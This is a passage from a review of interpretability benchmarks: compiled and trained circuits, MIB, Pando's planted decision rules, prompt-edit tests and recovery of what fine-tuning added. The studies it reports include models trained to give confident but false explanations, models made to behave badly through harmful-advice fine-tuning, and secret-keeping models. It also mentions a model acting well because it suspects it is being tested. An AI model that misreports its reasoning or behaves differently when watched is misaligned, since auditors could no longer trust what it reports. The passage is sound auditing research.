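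Their main example computes the share of characters so far that are "x", as Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer does. For the text "xacx", the program first marks each x as 1 and every other character as 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler gives every variable its own directions in the activations. In this model, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running share. Anyone who probes the model or removes a component can therefore look up what the result should be.

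Lindner and colleagues proposed using compiled models to test probes, attribution methods and causal interventions, but did not run the tests themselves. These models are easy to read because most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction, which also makes them very different from trained models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the compiler often uses more layers than the program needs.

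In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make networks look more natural while keeping their workings known. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 to follow the circuits of compiled programs and one to follow a simplified circuit for completing sentences with the right name.

- The network has to give the right output on ordinary inputs.
- Each step of the circuit has a matching component in the network. The researchers replace the component's activation with its value on another input and make the same replacement in the circuit. The network's output then has to change exactly as the circuit's does.
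- When they make such a replacement in a component outside the circuit, the output has to stay the same.

Earlier versions of this training lacked the third goal, and components outside the intended circuit ended up performing part of the computation. With that goal, the weights of the trained networks are spread much like those of ordinary networks. One remaining weakness is that some outputs change when the researchers set components outside the circuit to zero. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they also consider zeroing unreliable. Their training lets outside components contribute a constant, which only zeroing removes.

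They tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks, scoring each method by the area under the ROC curve for identifying the connections that belong to the circuit. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output, did best. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages the gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits worked out by hand had shown little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

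This ranking may be partly due to how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every replacement gave the right result. Small gradients would hurt subnetwork probing and the basic form of attribution patching, but not ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. The gradient methods might not have this disadvantage on ordinary networks.

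### A benchmark with one known circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, make it possible to check how well rankings on a known circuit carry over. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuit-finding methods on four ordinary language models and on one model trained in the InterpBench way. For the ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, they measure how much of the model's behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces:

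faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and "nothing" means that every component's value is replaced with its value from a different input. If the preference is 4 in the intact model, −2 with everything replaced, and 2.5 with everything outside the circuit replaced, faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75. They calculate faithfulness for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so a smaller area is better.

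The known circuit and the two ordinary models in this table all complete sentences with names.

| Method | Known circuit: area under ROC curve (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: gap (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B: gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
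| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching, which measures the effects that attribution patching estimates, was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which links two components when the output of one resembles the input of the other, did almost as well as attribution patching on the known circuit but hardly better than random scores on Qwen. Only the version of attribution patching with averaged gradients did well in all three columns.

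The test with a known circuit uses only one small model, and random scores got 0.44 there instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Exact patching also tests one connection at a time, which can miss how connections work together. But the two kinds of score may also disagree because a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses.

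The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can locate a single variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. Suppose a model is adding 17 and 25, and the researchers replace the part of its activations that supposedly holds the carry with the same part from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If that part does hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

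Mueller and colleagues looked for the answer token in Gemma 2 2B on easy science questions. Distributed alignment search, which learns new directions from examples of correct swaps, scored 88% on average over the layers. Selecting from the model's own neurons scored 82%, and selecting from the features of a sparse autoencoder scored 70%. When the target was the carried digit in addition problems, all three methods scored only 31% to 33% in Gemma. The methods may have failed, or Gemma may add without carrying, in which case it has no carried digit to find.

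Researchers have since improved on these scores. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped them find circuits, and non-linear methods helped them find variables.

### Hidden decision rules in a fine-tuned model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted known rules in a full language model, Gemma 2 2B. The model reads a description with ten named fields, such as a car's colour, year and horsepower, and answers yes or no according to a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies, 20 for each combination of tree depth, scenario (buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy) and type of explanation. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples.

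The researchers varied how the models were trained to explain their answers, since a tool may look useful only because nobody has tried asking the model. A third of the models learned to give a true reason for each answer. Another third learned to give a confident but false reason, citing fields that play no part in the decision. The rest were not trained to explain themselves.

For each model, GPT-5.1 receives ten descriptions, the model's answers, and one tool's output on those descriptions, and uses them to write down the rule. GPT-4.1 then uses that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new descriptions. The score is how often the predictions match the model's answers. The table gives averages over 240 models per column, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

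| What the agent has besides the ten answers | No explanations | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
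| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Nothing, but a search over decision trees replaces the language models | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model worked better than any tool when the explanations were true. When they were absent or misleading, gradients and relevance patching (a refinement of gradient attribution) added about three to five points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates mid-network activations into words, gave no reliable gain.

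The last row makes the gains look smaller. The tree search uses only the ten answers and the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree, yet with misleading explanations it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add for an ideal predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer beyond the examples and the explanation. If the output adds nothing new, the gain should be zero, but a language model doesn't extract everything from ten examples, so a tool can still help by drawing attention to something they already show. Some of the three to five points may have come from this.

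How well the agents identified the rule's fields is better evidence for gradients. For models without explanations, the F1 score for this was 78.4% with relevance patching, 68.0% with the tree search and 61.6% with the ten answers alone. The advantage of relevance patching over the answers alone grew with the depth of the tree and reached 22.7 points for rules with four fields. Accuracy improved much less for those rules, because a deep tree also has many thresholds, and knowing the right fields doesn't reveal them.

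To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues converted each tool's output into a score for every field and analysed what the scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variance in scores from relevance patching and 19.0% for plain gradients, but at most 2.3% for the other tools. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. For example, "colour" might get a high score in every model, whether or not the rule used it. The other tools detect what the text is about, which the agent can already learn by reading it.

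A coding agent tried 78 variants in about 25 hours, searching for a better method than relevance patching. It raised accuracy by one to two points, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new source of information in the network.

### Ordinary behaviour and edited prompts

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines surprising answers from ordinary models, where nobody had planted the behaviours, and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigators renamed the parameters to a and b, which shows that the original names had caused most of these mistakes.

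Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, carried out thousands of such investigations, with about 10 to 15 edits per investigation in the evaluation data. Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible too, because they involve causes that the investigator chose to test. Karvonen and colleagues score only the measured effects of the edits, because the full explanation of a behaviour may still be wrong or incomplete.

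In the test, a second language model reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. It can also use one of three tools up to five times. The first answers questions about activations, the second describes activations in sentences, and the third lists the active features of a sparse autoencoder. Earlier researchers had used all three successfully on models with planted behaviours.

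None of the tools helped the predictors. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the change in the area under the ROC curve was between −0.012 and +0.004 across the settings tried, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for Qwen3 8B and for predictors from two other companies. The predictors did use the tools' output, but the cases where it misled them offset the cases where it helped.

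The output usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. In the output of the tool that writes sentences, a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit mattered. This fits the Pando result, where most tools reflected the content of the text rather than its role in the decision.

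Some researchers defend such tools as a source of ideas to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to older language models without mentioning the cause, and the models named the cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The study covered only four cases, and people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

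Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy, because anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need a tool to predict what the edit will do. Tools matter most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. These questions have no available answers to score a tool against. They argue that the best substitute is to test tools on other questions about why a model did something, where the answers are known. A tool that does better on the proxy may deserve more trust in cases nobody can check, while failure is a reason to doubt it. They acknowledge that this works only to the extent that the causes that prompt edits reveal resemble the ones people want tools to find.

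### Recovering what fine-tuning added

These tests concern how one model reaches its answers, but a measure of transfer has to show what changed between two models. Researchers can test such a measure by teaching a model a chosen fact or behaviour through fine-tuning, then trying to recover it by comparing the model before and after. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), using 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had trained on harmful advice that made them behave badly in general, six had learned to hint at a secret word without revealing it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

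Their method never uses the fine-tuning data. They run 10,000 unrelated web texts through both models and record the middle layer's activations on each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they average the difference:

δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

To interpret this average, they insert it into another prompt and see which words the model predicts. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the predicted words included "culinary", and with the average added, the model answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe. For the model with a preference for cats, the top predicted words were "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

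Minder and colleagues then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also question both models, and had another model grade its description of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only ask questions, and specific details over 30 times as well. The second ratio is large partly because those agents found almost none of the details. The agent's descriptions were sometimes incomplete. For a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, it recognised the cake training only as technical instruction in cooking, and scored three out of five.

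These differences are easy to read because all the examples in such a fine-tuning set share one topic, so training can push the activations in the same direction on every text, related or not. This limits what the differences show. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. They suspect the shift is a form of overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of it, but sometimes also made the model learn the planted content less well.

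The size of such a change is therefore a poor measure of how much a model learned. Two models could learn the same false fact, one with a large shift and one with almost none, depending on what else was in the training data. TX-Ray's distances could have the same weakness, because a constant shift can change which neuron is most active on many unrelated words.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares methods that look for individual features instead of an average difference. An ordinary crosscoder uses most of its capacity for what the two models share, so it can miss a small change. The new version reserves some features for differences between the models. It recovered a relevant feature in all ten fine-tuned models tested, compared with six for an earlier method, DSF. Standard crosscoders succeeded on five models when they could use 200 features at a time and on four with 400.

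A feature counted as recovered if strengthening it produced the planted behaviour and the texts that activated it most were relevant. This is good evidence that the features matter. But the count leaves out how many irrelevant features each method reported, which would matter to someone who didn't know what had been planted.

Both experiments examined what fine-tuning had added, but a measure of transfer should also show how much it added. A researcher could test this by planting the same false facts with 10, 100 and 1,000 documents, adding enough ordinary text to keep the total constant. A good measure should rise as the model states the false facts more firmly, and it should barely change when all the documents are ordinary text.

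### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to all these tests is that a method may succeed on a built case because of how someone built it. The experiments with prompt edits strongly support this objection. Tools that had helped to uncover planted behaviours did not help with natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues' explanation, which is consistent with Minder and colleagues' results, is that narrow fine-tuning leaves something conspicuous in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can find it by looking for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

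Defenders of testing on models built with known workings reply that a method's failure there is informative even if its success isn't. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task won't give faithful results on the largest models. Zhong and colleagues make the same argument about Pando. Most tools added nothing even though its rules are short and its fields have names, so they conclude that real audits are probably at least as hard.

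This reply holds only if the built case is easier in every way that matters to the method, and sometimes it isn't. The networks in InterpBench have unusually small gradients, so a gradient method could fail on them but work elsewhere. Exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit but best of all on GPT-2. In Pando, the sparse autoencoders came from a public collection trained before the rules were planted, so they may have had no features for those rules. A behaviour that a model learned in its original training wouldn't cause that problem.

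The prompt-edit experiment largely resolves this last doubt for sparse autoencoders, because its autoencoders described unmodified models, the behaviours were natural, and the features still didn't help. The two failures would need different explanations, so together they are much harder to dismiss than either would be alone. The success of gradients hasn't yet had a second test of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradient attribution, although it is the one approach that helped in Pando and it needs no change to the prompt. They have released their data, so someone could check whether a large gradient on the names "max" and "min" would have revealed the cause of Gemma's mistake.
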